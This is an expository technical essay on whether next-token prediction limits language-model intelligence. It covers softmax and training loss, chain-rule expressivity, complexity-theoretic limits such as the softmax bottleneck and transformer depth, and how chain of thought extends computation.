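# Whether Token Prediction Limits the Intelligence of a Model

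## What a language model puts out and how it is trained

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a text and gives a probability for each token, or piece of text, that could come next. Such models run chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, as well as agents, which operate other software on a user's behalf. The models write one token at a time, and much of their training consists of predicting the next token of existing text. Some critics conclude that such a system cannot be a general intelligence, however fluent it is. Others reply that tokens are only an output channel, through which a system with any level of intelligence could act.

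The two camps often mean different things by "next-token prediction". The differences are easiest to see by looking at how a model processes one sentence, and then at how the model is trained.

### From a sentence to the next token

Suppose a user types "The cat sat on the" for a model to continue. A small program first cuts the text into tokens, which are items from a fixed list called the vocabulary. In English, most tokens correspond roughly to words, but the program splits many words into parts, and it splits words in other languages more. In their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in the twelve-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy.

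Each token has an index number, which the network replaces with an embedding, a list of perhaps 768 or 1,024 numbers that represents the token. The embeddings then pass through many layers of arithmetic. This run from input to output, called a forward pass, produces one score for every token in the vocabulary. A vocabulary can hold more than 100,000 tokens, but the example below uses four, with invented scores.

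The softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}$$

Here $u_i$ is the score of token $i$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Raising $e$ to the power of the score makes every value positive, and dividing by the total makes the values add up to 1.

| Next token | Score $u$ | $e^u$ | Probability | Probability at temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
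| mat | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| sofa | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| roof | 0.0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| moon | −1.0 | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

The network outputs only probabilities, and a separate rule picks the token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here "mat", which according to Jurafsky and Martin tends to give generic and repetitive text. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so it picks "mat" about 64 times in a hundred and "moon" about three times. A full vocabulary contains many very unlikely tokens, and their combined probability is high enough that sampling sometimes picks one and produces a strange sentence. A common remedy is to divide every score by a number called the temperature before applying the softmax. The last column of the table shows that with a temperature of 0.5, "mat" becomes more probable and the probability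 of "moon" falls almost to zero.

Suppose the program draws "mat". It appends this token to the input, and the next forward pass takes "The cat sat on the mat" and computes new scores for the next token. This loop, called autoregressive generation, repeats until the program draws a special end marker. Each step depends on all the text so far, including the user's words and the model's own earlier tokens, and that text can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens.

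### Training on the next token, and training without one

Training sets the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers that its arithmetic uses. The first stage, pretraining, works through a very large body of existing text, most of it from the web. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has 405 billion parameters, and its training text came to more than 15 trillion tokens. At each position the network gives its probabilities for the next token, and the training program looks up which token really came next. The error at that position is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true token. The pretraining loss is the average of these errors:

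$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

where $x_t$ is the true token at position $t$ and $T$ is the number of tokens.

Suppose the training text is "The cat sat on the mat and purred", and the model gives probabilities of 0.64 to "mat", 0.25 to "and" and 0.10 to "purred". The error for each token is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, so the three errors are 0.45, 1.39 and 2.30. Their average, called the loss, is 1.38. The error would be zero if the model gave the true token a probability of 1, and it grows without bound as that probability nears zero. An algorithm called gradient descent then shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. If the probability of "purred" rises from 0.10 to 0.20 and the other two stay the same, the loss falls to 1.15.

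In teacher forcing, the model is trained to predict each token with the true earlier tokens as input. When it predicts the token after "mat", its input contains "mat", even if it had put most of its probability on "sofa". When the model is in use, there is no true text to supply, so if "sofa" is drawn, the next forward pass has "sofa" in its input. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) argue that these two situations must be treated separately because each can go wrong in its own way. They describe a simple path-finding task on which teacher forcing fails to teach the right first step.

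A base model, which has been through pretraining only, does little but continue text. For The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026), the journalist Kelsey Piper gave GPT-2, a small and old base model, the prompt "who was the president in 1880". It continued with an invented passage about a president who resigned under fire. Larger base models do better, but they too can treat a request as text to extend. Developers therefore continue with instruction tuning, which trains the model on instructions paired with good responses. The loss is the same as in pretraining, but only the response tokens count toward it.

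Reinforcement learning trains a model on rewards instead of the true next token. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 1* describes the general form, in which a learner takes an action in each of a series of states and collects rewards, and training aims to maximize the total reward. For a language model, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the reward often comes only at the end. Jurafsky and Martin use a word problem about a man who feeds the birds one cup of seed a day from December through February. The model generates whole solutions, a program checks whether each one ends in 90, and training makes the tokens in the solutions that do more probable. Nobody has to supply the intermediate steps, so the model can learn a way of solving such problems that no training text contains. When no program can check the result, developers can use rankings of alternative responses, made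 by people or by another model.

The share of training that consists of next-token prediction varies between models. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes 2018 to 2023 as the era of scaling up pretraining, followed by a shift to adding large amounts of reinforcement learning. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* reports that the company used more computing power to train its coding model after pretraining than to pretrain the base model. This is probably not yet typical. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimated how best to divide a fixed amount of computing power between pretraining and reinforcement learning in small models. The best share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% at 50 million parameters to about 28% at 680 million. Commercial models are far larger, so these results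 are better evidence that the share rises with model size than of what it should be in a commercial model.

### Three meanings of "next-token prediction"

Writers use "next-token prediction" to mean an output format, a way of generating text and a training objective. *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025), a survey, calls it the dominant paradigm for both training and decoding. Jurafsky and Martin tell students that answering a question, following an instruction and training are all "just predicting tokens". This broad usage is harmless in an introduction, but it causes problems in an argument about limits, because people then mistake evidence about one of the three for evidence about the others.

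A language model's output format is a list of probabilities, one for each item in its vocabulary, which the network produces at each forward pass. A program can use these probabilities without generating any text. For example, it can classify a sentence's sentiment by giving the model "The sentiment of the sentence 'I like Jackie Chan' is:" and comparing the probabilities of "positive" and "negative". The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2024), listed image patches, audio chunks, action choices and molecules as things other than text that tokens could represent. Agents already use tokens to take actions. In one of Jurafsky and Martin's examples, a model has to find out what other device controls the program that Apple's remote control was designed for. The model writes a search command as tokens, and other software runs the search and adds the result to the text. When the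 first search for the program finds nothing, the model writes a corrected one.

Autoregressive generation is the loop that draws a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. This loop runs when the model is used to generate text, but pretraining with teacher forcing does not involve it.

The training objective is the loss computed above. It can change while the other two stay the same. In reinforcement learning, for example, the model still puts out a probability for each token and still writes from left to right, but the 0.64 for "mat" is now only the probability that the system will write "mat", and no longer an estimate of how some existing text continues.

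Much of the public disagreement comes from this ambiguity. Piper argues that today's assistants are not simply next-token predictors, since predicting text is only one stage of their training. A reader objected in the comments that all language models are next-token predictors at every stage, and that later training merely shifts the distribution. The reader is right about the format and the loop, and Piper is right about the objective. Their substantive disagreement is about where the ability comes from. Piper credits the later training with almost all the intelligent behaviour that people observe, while the reader holds that almost all the information is already in the base model. Settling that question requires experiments that vary the training, since the answer doesn't depend on how the terms are defined.

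Two further things lie outside all three meanings. One is the architecture, which is the design of the network. Jurafsky and Martin can explain sampling and the loss while treating the network as a black box that takes in tokens and puts out probabilities. The network may be a transformer, as most current models are, or something quite different, such as a state space model. A weakness of transformers is therefore not automatically a weakness of token prediction.

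The other is what a particular network computes once training has set its parameters. Two networks might both give "mat" a probability of 0.64, even though one has in effect stored how often "mat" follows "sat on the" and the other uses some internal representation of cats and the things they sit on. Both would have a loss of 0.45 when the next word is "mat", and their output format wouldn't distinguish them. The blogger Scott Alexander makes a related point in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), where he calls the emphasis on next-token prediction a confusion of levels.

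### What would count as a limit on intelligence

There is no agreed definition of intelligence to measure these systems against. Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, notes that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter gathered some seventy definitions from experts and found that no two quite agreed. "Artificial general intelligence" has no agreed definition either, and Musser observes in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that its meaning has shifted since the term left the technical literature.

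To discuss limits, it is enough to define intelligence in terms of tasks. A system is more generally intelligent if it can do a wider range of tasks, and harder ones within that range, including tasks unlike those in its training. A full general intelligence would match capable people at nearly everything they do with their minds. This definition requires only some way to tell whether a system has done a task. It does not require intelligence to be a single quantity, an assumption that Brock criticizes.

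A feature such as the output format sets a strict limit if some kind of task is out of reach for every system with that feature, whatever its size and training. Many claims in the debate are weaker, namely that the feature makes certain abilities require a lot of resources or unlikely to emerge from training at a realistic scale. These weaker limits can matter a great deal in practice, but a larger or differently trained system might overcome them.

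Consciousness is a separate question, and so is "real understanding" if that means more than performance. If a model writes a proof that a proof-checking program accepts, the proof counts towards the range and difficulty of what the model can do, whether or not the model had any experience or insight. A person can consistently believe that no language model understands anything and that language models will outdo people at most intellectual work.

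The first of two main positions is that the output format does not limit a model's intelligence. By the chain rule of probability, a sufficiently good next-token predictor can reproduce any distribution over texts, and a text can contain a proof, a program or a series of commands. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* goes further and finds no clear ceiling in the prediction task itself. The second position is that the training objective shapes which capabilities arise, and training on the next token may leave some of them out. Bachmann and Nagarajan hold this view about tasks that require looking ahead, and they attribute the problem to training rather than left-to-right generation. The 2025 survey cites a growing body of work that traces such failures to structural problems with next-token prediction that more scale would not fix.

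Both positions can be true. Chess players can exchange moves by post, written as strings such as "Nf3", and the notation does not limit how well they play. Someone who learned the game only by guessing the next move in the records of club matches might still have gaps that practice against opponents would have closed. Those gaps would come from how the player learned rather than from the notation, so showing that the notation is adequate would not show that the player has no gaps.

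## What a stream of tokens can express

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, proposed a test of machine intelligence conducted entirely in text. An interrogator questions two hidden players, a man and a woman, and tries to tell which is which. A machine then takes the man's part, and the test is whether the interrogator is wrong as often as before. Turing wanted the answers typewritten, ideally over a teleprinter between two rooms, so that tone of voice would not help the interrogator.

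A human player in this game sends one character at a time from a small fixed set through a teleprinter, much as a language model outputs tokens. The player cannot use voice, facial expressions or gestures, but can still explain a proof, plan a journey or write a program. If a person can show general intelligence this way, then sending symbols one at a time does not by itself rule it out.

Tokens can stand for actions as well as words, because a short string of tokens can label each action in a finite set. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, three tokens can distinguish a million billion actions. Tokens can also represent continuous quantities, such as a robot's joint angles, after rounding. But one token from such a vocabulary carries at most about 16.6 bits, so a task that requires fast, precise actions may need more tokens per second than a given system can produce. Faster hardware raises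 that rate, so this limit is practical rather than strict.

Even if a stream of tokens can express intelligent thought, that doesn't show that the system producing it is intelligent. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Ned Block (1981) described an imaginary machine that passes Turing's test by looking up its replies. Its programmers list every possible typed conversation of up to an hour in which one party comes across as a sensible person, and store the list in the machine. Each time the judge types a remark, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with everything said so far, picks one and types the reply that comes next. Block concluded that this machine has no intelligence, and that whether a system is intelligent must therefore depend partly on how it produces its behaviour. A published reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, disputes that last step and argues that the machine's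 linguistic behaviour matters, rather than its internal processes.

If intelligence is measured by the range and difficulty of the tasks a system can do, Block's machine still falls short. It has replies only for conversations someone has already written out, and none beyond the first hour. No one could build it, either. With only ten sensible choices for each token, a list of 1,000-token conversations would have 10^1000 entries, while the observable universe has roughly 10^80 atoms. A real system has to compute its replies from something far smaller than the list. The harder question about the output format is therefore what a system of feasible size can compute one token at a time.

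### The chain rule and its hidden cost

Autoregressive generation, like Block's machine, bases each choice on all the text so far. In principle this puts nothing out of reach, because the chain rule of probability breaks the probability of any sequence into next-token probabilities:

$$P(a,b,c)=P(a)\times P(b\mid a)\times P(c\mid a,b)$$

This is the rule for a sequence of three tokens, $a$, $b$ and $c$. Each further token adds one more factor, its probability given all the tokens before it.

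Suppose that we want a generator that writes four three-token sentences with the probabilities in the second column below.

| Sentence | Wanted probability | First token | Second, given the first | Third, given the first two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cats chase mice | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| cats chase dogs | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| cats fear dogs | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| dogs chase cats | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

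Three of the sentences begin with "cats", and their probabilities add up to 0.80, so the first token is "cats" with probability 0.80. Two of those three continue with "chase", and their probabilities add up to 0.60, so the probability of "chase" after "cats" is 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75. Multiplying along the first row gives 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.45, the intended probability of that sentence. The same procedure works for any distribution over sequences, including one in which every sequence is a correct proof. A softmax never gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1, but it can come as close as needed.

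A correct next-token probability takes every possible ending into account, so choosing one token at a time does not have to ignore where the sentence is going, as some people object. Suppose we want only the sentences that end in "dogs". Two remain, with probabilities of 0.15 and 0.20, and dividing each by their total of 0.35 gives 0.43 and 0.57. The probability of "chase" after "cats" falls from 0.75 to 0.43 because "cats chase" now has fewer acceptable endings.

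*Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2026) points out that the chain rule holds for every distribution, however hard its next-token probabilities are to compute. To get the 0.80 for "cats", we added up the probabilities of the three sentences that begin with "cats". With a vocabulary of 100,000 and sentences of twenty tokens, there could be 10^95 such sentences. Many distributions have shortcuts that avoid the sum. A stored table of all the answers would avoid it too, but that table would be equivalent to Block's list.

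### Why the order of writing matters

Some text is easy for a program to produce but probably hard to generate one token at a time from the preceding text alone. A program can pick two prime numbers, say 53 and 61, multiply them and print "3233 = 53 × 61". This takes very little computation, even with primes of several hundred digits, because the program keeps the primes in memory while it prints the product. A generator that has only the text so far must find the factors from the product, and nobody has published an efficient way for ordinary computers to do that with very large numbers.

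Multiplying primes is a candidate one-way function, meaning a function $f$ for which computing $f(x)$ from $x$ is easy but finding any input that gives a particular output is hard. Arnon and colleagues use one-way functions to prove a general result about what they call sequential samplers, which have one randomized circuit for each position in the text. Each circuit takes all the earlier tokens as input and produces the next one. The circuits must be efficient, meaning that their size grows no faster than some fixed power of the text's length, but their design is otherwise unrestricted. The result therefore doesn't depend on the training method or the type of network.

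The basic sampler is stateless, meaning that only the text passes from one step to the next. Ordinary language models fit this description. They store intermediate results between steps to save time, but a fresh pass over the text could recompute all of them.

The target in the proof is the pair $(f(X), X)$, where $X$ is a string of $n$ random bits. Arnon and colleagues assume that $f$ is one-way even against efficient circuits designed separately for each input length. They then prove that the output of every efficient stateless sampler differs from the target by more than $\log n$ in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, which is zero for a perfect match. If a sampler came closer, someone could try to invert $f$ by giving it a value of $f(x)$ as the text so far and letting it continue. The next $n$ bits would be an input that $f$ maps to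 that value at least one time in $n$, which is too often if $f$ is one-way.

The difficulty disappears if the sampler writes $X$ first, because it can draw $n$ random bits and every later step can read them to compute $f(X)$. A generator that can insert tokens anywhere can therefore produce the original pair exactly, by writing $X$ and then placing $f(X)$ in front of it.

A small amount of private memory gives a sampler only a limited advantage. Arnon and colleagues show that a stateless sampler can imitate one with $k$ bits of private state if its circuit is larger by a factor that grows roughly as $2^k$. For ten bits the factor is about a thousand, which is manageable, but for a hundred bits it could be about $10^{30}$. Encryption relies on pseudorandom generators, programs that stretch a short random seed into a long string that looks random. The result implies that no efficient sampler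 whose private memory grows only with the logarithm of the string's length can reproduce the output of a secure pseudorandom generator almost exactly, whatever fixed order it writes the bits in.

All this depends on one-way functions existing. If every efficiently computable function were easy to invert on average, efficient token-by-token generation could match every distribution that an ordinary efficient program can produce. Cryptography as we know it would also be impossible.

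The theorem limits generators that must write $f(X)$ before $X$, without writing any working beforehand. In practice, a model can usually write $X$ in hidden output, such as a chain of thought, and then write the pair. It can also run a program that draws $X$ and multiplies to get $f(X)$. The theorem is therefore strong evidence against the idea that the chain rule alone settles what token prediction can express, but it gives little reason to think that any task a user cares about is out of reach.

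### Problems that are easy to check and hard to continue

Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021), in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, found a related limit for models that, like language models, compute an explicit probability for each possible next token. Their theorems cover every such model whose running time and number of parameters grow at most polynomially with the length of the text. The limit holds even with the best possible parameters, so more data or longer training would not help.

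They assume that NP is not contained in P/poly. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. P/poly is the class of problems that an efficient program can solve when given a moderate amount of precomputed advice for each input length. Trained parameters are advice of this kind, so the assumption means that some problems with easily checked solutions stay hard even for a program with ideal parameters. This assumption is weaker than that of Arnon and colleagues, who need one-way functions of a kind that could not exist if NP were contained in P/poly.

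The distribution in the proof consists of logical formulas, each followed by a solution. One formula in the paper is

$$(A_1 \lor \lnot A_2 \lor A_3) \land (A_1 \lor \lnot A_4)$$

and the string 1101, which makes $A_1$, $A_2$ and $A_4$ true and $A_3$ false, is a solution. Given a formula and a proposed solution, a simple program can check whether they belong together. The trouble comes when the text contains only the formula. The probability that the next bit is 1 is above zero exactly when some solution starts with 1.

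A model that could compute this probability could solve any formula puzzle. For any formula $\varphi$, we can build a new formula that is true if $A_1$ is false or $\varphi$ holds for the remaining variables. The new formula always has a solution, but it has one that starts with 1 only if $\varphi$ has a solution. A single next-token probability therefore determines whether $\varphi$ is solvable, a problem that no efficient program can solve in general under the assumption.

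Lin and colleagues draw several conclusions of increasing strength. No model of this type matches the distribution exactly, or even gives nonzero probability to all the valid strings and no others. Any such model that gives nonzero probability to every valid string also gives some invalid string at least as much probability as a valid one. Finally, for some distributions, no such model can approximate the nonzero next-token probabilities to within any constant factor, even if it may use randomness and be wrong a third of the time.

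These are worst-case results about what happens as texts get longer. For any fixed length, a large enough model could succeed by storing all the answers. Lin and colleagues don't know whether most easily checked sets of strings cause the same problem. The results also concern the probability a model assigns to the string itself. A model can still read a formula and a proposed solution and then write "valid" or "invalid", because the text already contains everything needed to check the solution.

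Lin and colleagues also show that a model can avoid this limit by writing a hidden string that the final text leaves out. With hidden strings of moderate length, autoregressive models can produce exactly the valid strings of any problem in NP. The hidden string has to come before the visible text, because adding one afterwards gives no extra power. In the formula example, the model could write the solution in the hidden string, then a formula that fits it, and then the solution again, just as it could write $X$ before $f(X)$.

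Requirements on the end of a text raise a similar problem. Pachet and Roy (2026), in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, study how to get a fixed model's exact distribution over texts that meet some condition. If the condition is on the beginning, the model can just continue from there, but a condition on the ending changes the correct probability of every earlier token, as it did for the sentences that end in "dogs".

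The proof uses a model that writes $m$ random bits, which stand for a proposed solution to a formula with $m$ variables. If the bits solve the formula, the text ends there. If not, the model adds one of two extra symbols at random before the text ends. With three variables, each text that contains a solution has probability 1/8 and every other text has probability 1/16. The most probable text therefore contains a solution if one exists, so finding that text is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. The total probability of texts that end right after the third bit, multiplied by eight, is the number of solutions. Computing the total probability of all texts of a given length is therefore #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem in NP. Both results hold even though each next-token probability is easy to compute.

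Pachet and Roy connect this to the familiar near misses of language models asked for a line with exactly twelve syllables or a given rhyme. The theorems are consistent with those failures but don't show that computational hardness causes them. A user who asks for a twelve-syllable line wants one good line, not a draw from the exact distribution over all such lines. A system can write several drafts, count the syllables and keep the best, and Pachet and Roy agree that reranking and search help substantially.

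### The width of the output layer

The theorems above allow any efficient computation to produce the next-token probabilities. In practice, most language models compute these probabilities with the same kind of final layer, whose shape adds another restriction.

Just before the output, the network represents the text so far as a list of $D$ numbers, called the hidden state. $D$ is usually a few thousand at most, far less than the vocabulary size $V$. The output layer also has a list of $D$ numbers for each token. To score a token, it multiplies that token's list by the hidden state entry by entry and adds up the results. The scores form a table with a row for every context and a column for every token. The rank of this table is the smallest number of rows needed to build all the others by scaling and adding, and here it is at most $D$. Turning the scores into log-probabilities shifts every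 score in a row by the same amount, which can raise the rank by one, so the limit becomes $D+1$. If the true log-probabilities of text have a higher rank than that, no choice of parameters reproduces them exactly. Researchers call this limit the softmax bottleneck.

For example, suppose $D$ is 2, the vocabulary is "north", "south", "east" and "west", and each token's vector points in its compass direction. If the hidden state is $(a, b)$, then "east" scores $a$, "west" scores $-a$, "north" scores $b$ and "south" scores $-b$. Opposite tokens' scores sum to zero, so the probability of "east" times that of "west" always equals the probability of "north" times that of "south". The layer therefore cannot give "east" and "west" 0.45 each and the other two 0.05 each. Training could change the token vectors to make this distribution possible, but that would rule out others.

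The layer can still make any token the most probable. With a hidden state of $(2, 0)$, the probability of "east" is 0.78, and with $(5, 0)$ it is 0.99. *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) proves that whenever $D$ is at least 2, a layer can place any number of tokens around a circle, and a hidden state that points at the most likely token can give it the correct probability to any precision. A model that always picks the most probable token therefore loses nothing in principle. The restriction affects the exact probabilities of the less likely tokens, which matter only when a program samples.

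Godey and Artzi argue that the narrow layer does more damage during training. In the earlier example with "mat", "sofa", "roof" and "moon", suppose the true token is "mat". The gradient for each score is the predicted probability minus the true outcome, which is 0.64 − 1 = −0.36 for "mat" and 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03 for the others. Training moves each score in the opposite direction to its gradient, so the score for "mat" goes up and the rest go down. With a full vocabulary, the gradient has $V$ entries, but the output layer reduces it to $D$ numbers as it passes back to the rest of the network.

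They measured the loss in several families of models, including GPT-2, Llama 3 and Qwen 3. Between 95% and 99% of the gradient's norm, its length as a vector, lay in directions that the output layer cancels. Because perpendicular parts of a vector combine by Pythagoras's theorem, the part that survives has 14–31% of the original length, not 1–5%. This agrees with the similarity of roughly 0.1 to 0.3 that they report between the original gradient and the surviving part. The loss is still severe, and much of what gets through is noise spread over unlikely tokens.

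To see whether this slows learning, Godey and Artzi trained eight models of about two billion parameters on 11 billion tokens each. The models differed only in the effective width $D$ of the output layer, which ranged from 32 to 4,096. The widest model reached the narrowest one's final loss after 700 million tokens, about a sixteenth of the training. The average benchmark score rose from 42.0 to 50.8 across the range, but only from 50.5 to 50.8 between widths of 2,048 and 4,096, so most of the effect comes from widths far below those of large commercial models. A narrower layer also restricts which distributions the model can express, so this experiment does not isolate the training problem.

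Godey and Artzi designed a second experiment to isolate it. In an artificial language called SpamLang, each text is one randomly chosen symbol repeated over and over. A network with a $D$ of 576 can express this language perfectly for any vocabulary size. When the vocabulary had 131,072 symbols, however, training failed to converge properly at every learning rate they tried. But the total amount of training text stayed the same, so each symbol had only about five training texts at the largest vocabulary size, compared with more than 600 at the smallest. The larger vocabularies were therefore also harder to learn because there were fewer examples of each symbol.

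The obvious fixes did not work. Earlier designs that combine several softmax layers let a model express more distributions, but backpropagation still compresses the gradient to $D$ numbers. Godey and Artzi tried pushing the output layer's columns towards right angles with each other, penalizing updates that strayed from the full gradient, and sending the gradient back by a different route, but each of these made training slower.

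Godey and Artzi had more success in October 2026 with a second output layer. In *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026), the model predicts the next token both with the usual layer and by pointing to a token that already appears in the text, then mixes the two predictions. About 60% of the tokens in a common training set have already appeared in the preceding few thousand tokens, so the model can often copy the next token. The pointing layer passes much more of the gradient back because it chooses between earlier positions in the text instead of all the tokens in the vocabulary. At 1.7 billion parameters, models with the extra layer reached the final loss of ordinary models 1.25 to 2 times as fast, using about 3% more computation. Scores on standard benchmarks rose by less than one point on average.

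The new models also learned SpamLang at every vocabulary size, but this is weak evidence about gradients because the extra layer is designed to repeat earlier tokens. Two control experiments are more informative. When Godey and Artzi stopped the extra layer from sending gradients back to the rest of the network, most of the benefit disappeared. The extra layer also gave no improvement in models that read and write single bytes, whose vocabulary of 257 is smaller than $D$. Byte-level models also predict the next token, so the bottleneck comes from pairing a large vocabulary with a narrow layer, and a designer can change either one without giving up token prediction.

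## How much computation fits behind each token

Most of the computation in a forward pass happens in the layers below the output layer, which is the last step. The number of these layers limits how many reasoning steps, each depending on the previous one, the network can complete before producing a token.

Each layer of a transformer has two parts. The first, called attention, combines information at each position in the text with information from earlier positions. The second, a small network, processes the result at each position separately. All positions can be processed at the same time, but each layer needs the results of the layer below. A model with 80 layers therefore does 80 rounds of computation in sequence for every token, whether the question is a sum or a hard theorem. A longer text adds more positions to each round but does not add rounds.

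### A task that outgrows a fixed number of layers

Suppose five balls, A to E, lie in a row under five cups, and someone keeps swapping the cups. The task is to say where each ball ends up.

| Move | Arrangement afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | A B C D E |
| swap places 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| swap places 2 and 5 | B E C D A |
| swap places 1 and 3 | C E B D A |

The order of the moves matters, so counting how often each swap occurs is not enough. A person would update the arrangement after each move, so 1,000 moves would take 1,000 steps, each depending on the last. Combining neighbouring moves into pairs, then the pairs into fours, and so on, takes only ten rounds. But each doubling of the list adds another round, so a network with a fixed number of layers eventually has too few unless a better shortcut exists.

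In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) compared transformers with circuits made of threshold gates, which output 1 if at least a set number of their inputs are 1. They proved that such a circuit can reproduce every answer of a transformer that responds without writing intermediate steps, and that the circuit's depth, the largest number of gates between an input and the output, stays the same however long the text is. The proof assumes that the precision of the transformer's numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the text's length. Circuits of this kind can count, add and multiply, but complexity theorists doubt that they can track cups through a long series of swaps.

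The word "probably" is needed because nobody has proved that a fixed-depth method can't track the cups. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) explains that tracking permutations of five objects is among the hardest problems in a class called NC¹, so a fixed-depth method for the cups would give one for every problem in the class. Theorists think this is very unlikely. But it is still open whether fixed-depth threshold circuits can solve everything that ordinary efficient algorithms can, according to Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026).

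Less artificial tasks have the same structure. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) proves that working out a chess position from a list of moves, each given only by its starting and finishing squares, is as hard as tracking five objects. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023) points out that phrases such as "the child of the enemy of Ann" are similar, because each relation leads from one person to another much as a move takes a ball from one place to another.

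Merrill and Sabharwal's result applies only to sufficiently long inputs, so a real model may handle short ones easily. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) trained small transformers on lists of rearrangements of five objects, each drawn from the 60 that an even number of swaps can produce. The models learned to give the combined result of the rearrangements so far at every position, without writing out intermediate steps. Models with two layers kept track of about 8 items, those with four layers about 30, and those with eight layers about 110. Each doubling of the layers nearly quadrupled the number of items tracked, but for any given number of layers, that number levelled off as the lists grew.

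These figures don't show how well a commercial model would do, since it has many more layers but little or no training on this task. When the same researchers gave the problem in words to Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and allowed no reasoning before the answer, no model got more than 3% right, even with four items. Guessing would get 1.7%. The models did equally badly on two related tasks that a single forward pass can solve in principle, so their failure is stronger evidence about what they had learned than about their depth.

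Transformers have this shape because it lets a program process all positions of a known text at once, which makes training fast. Merrill and Sabharwal speculate that any architecture that is equally easy to run in parallel will have similar limits. If so, the limit comes from designing for fast training, and a network that predicted something other than tokens could have it too.

### Writing down the intermediate steps

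A model can get around the limit by writing down the arrangement after each move, so that the next forward pass has only one swap to make. A chain of thought works this way. Each token in it adds another full run through the layers, with the result of the previous run in the input.

How much this helps depends on the length of the chain. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out which problems a transformer can solve when it writes different numbers of intermediate tokens for an input of length $n$.

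| Intermediate tokens | Yes-or-no problems the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | At most those within reach of fixed-depth threshold circuits |
| About $\log n$ | At most those that need memory proportional to $\log n$ |
| Proportional to $n$ | All that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve, including the five cups |
| Up to a fixed power of $n$ | Exactly those that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

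For the last two rows, they showed how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a long tape. Each token records one step of the machine, including the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. To read the current place on the tape, the transformer adds up the earlier moves, finds the last step at which the machine was in the same place, and looks up the symbol it wrote then. The text thus serves as the machine's memory. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that transformers can simulate any Turing machine if there is no cap on the number of tokens.

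The generation loop therefore adds computing power, allowing deeper computation than a single pass. People who say that a system producing one token at a time must be shallow are describing only the single pass. The theorem is limited as evidence about real models because it uses an idealized form of attention and a slightly modified network, and it shows that suitable parameters exist but not that training would find them. Merrill and Sabharwal also expect that a polynomial number of passes through a large model would often take too much computation to be practical.

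Experiments show that trained models rely on what they have written. In tests by He and colleagues, four-layer models that wrote the running result after each item solved lists of every length tested, up to 128 items. When the researchers replaced the finished chain with filler before the model answered, accuracy fell to chance, between 1.5% and 1.9%. Filler tokens cannot replace the chain here because their content is fixed in advance. They give a transformer more room for parallel work but no more sequential steps, as *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) explains.

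However, models without a full chain can also fail for reasons other than depth. Models that learned to write only some of the running results, at regular intervals, stayed at chance accuracy. In principle a shorter chain should be enough, because a single pass can combine several items. Training evidently failed to find a solution that the network could represent.

The same test is harder to interpret on mathematics problems. Four open reasoning models lost 52 to 60 percentage points on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, when filler replaced their chains. But a finished chain usually contains the answer, so replacing the chain removes the answer too. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, Qwen3-32B got 33% right when it kept the first half of its chain, and that half already stated the answer in 38% of cases. The test shows that the final answer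 depends on the written text, but it cannot show that the model needed every step.

### Malach's theorem

If the loop adds so much, a very simple network may be enough inside it. Malach (2023), in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, proved such a result for linear predictors. For text made of 0s and 1s, a linear predictor multiplies every earlier token by a weight, adds up the results and writes 1 if the total reaches a threshold. On its own, it can't even tell whether exactly one of two bits is 1, because if each bit alone brings the total up to the threshold, both together do too.

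Yet Malach showed that for any function a computer can calculate efficiently, there is a dataset of token sequences from which a linear next-token predictor can efficiently learn to approximate that function. The sequences contain the intermediate results of the calculation. The predictor needs only a simple rule to produce each intermediate result, and generating one token after another chains these rules into a complex calculation.

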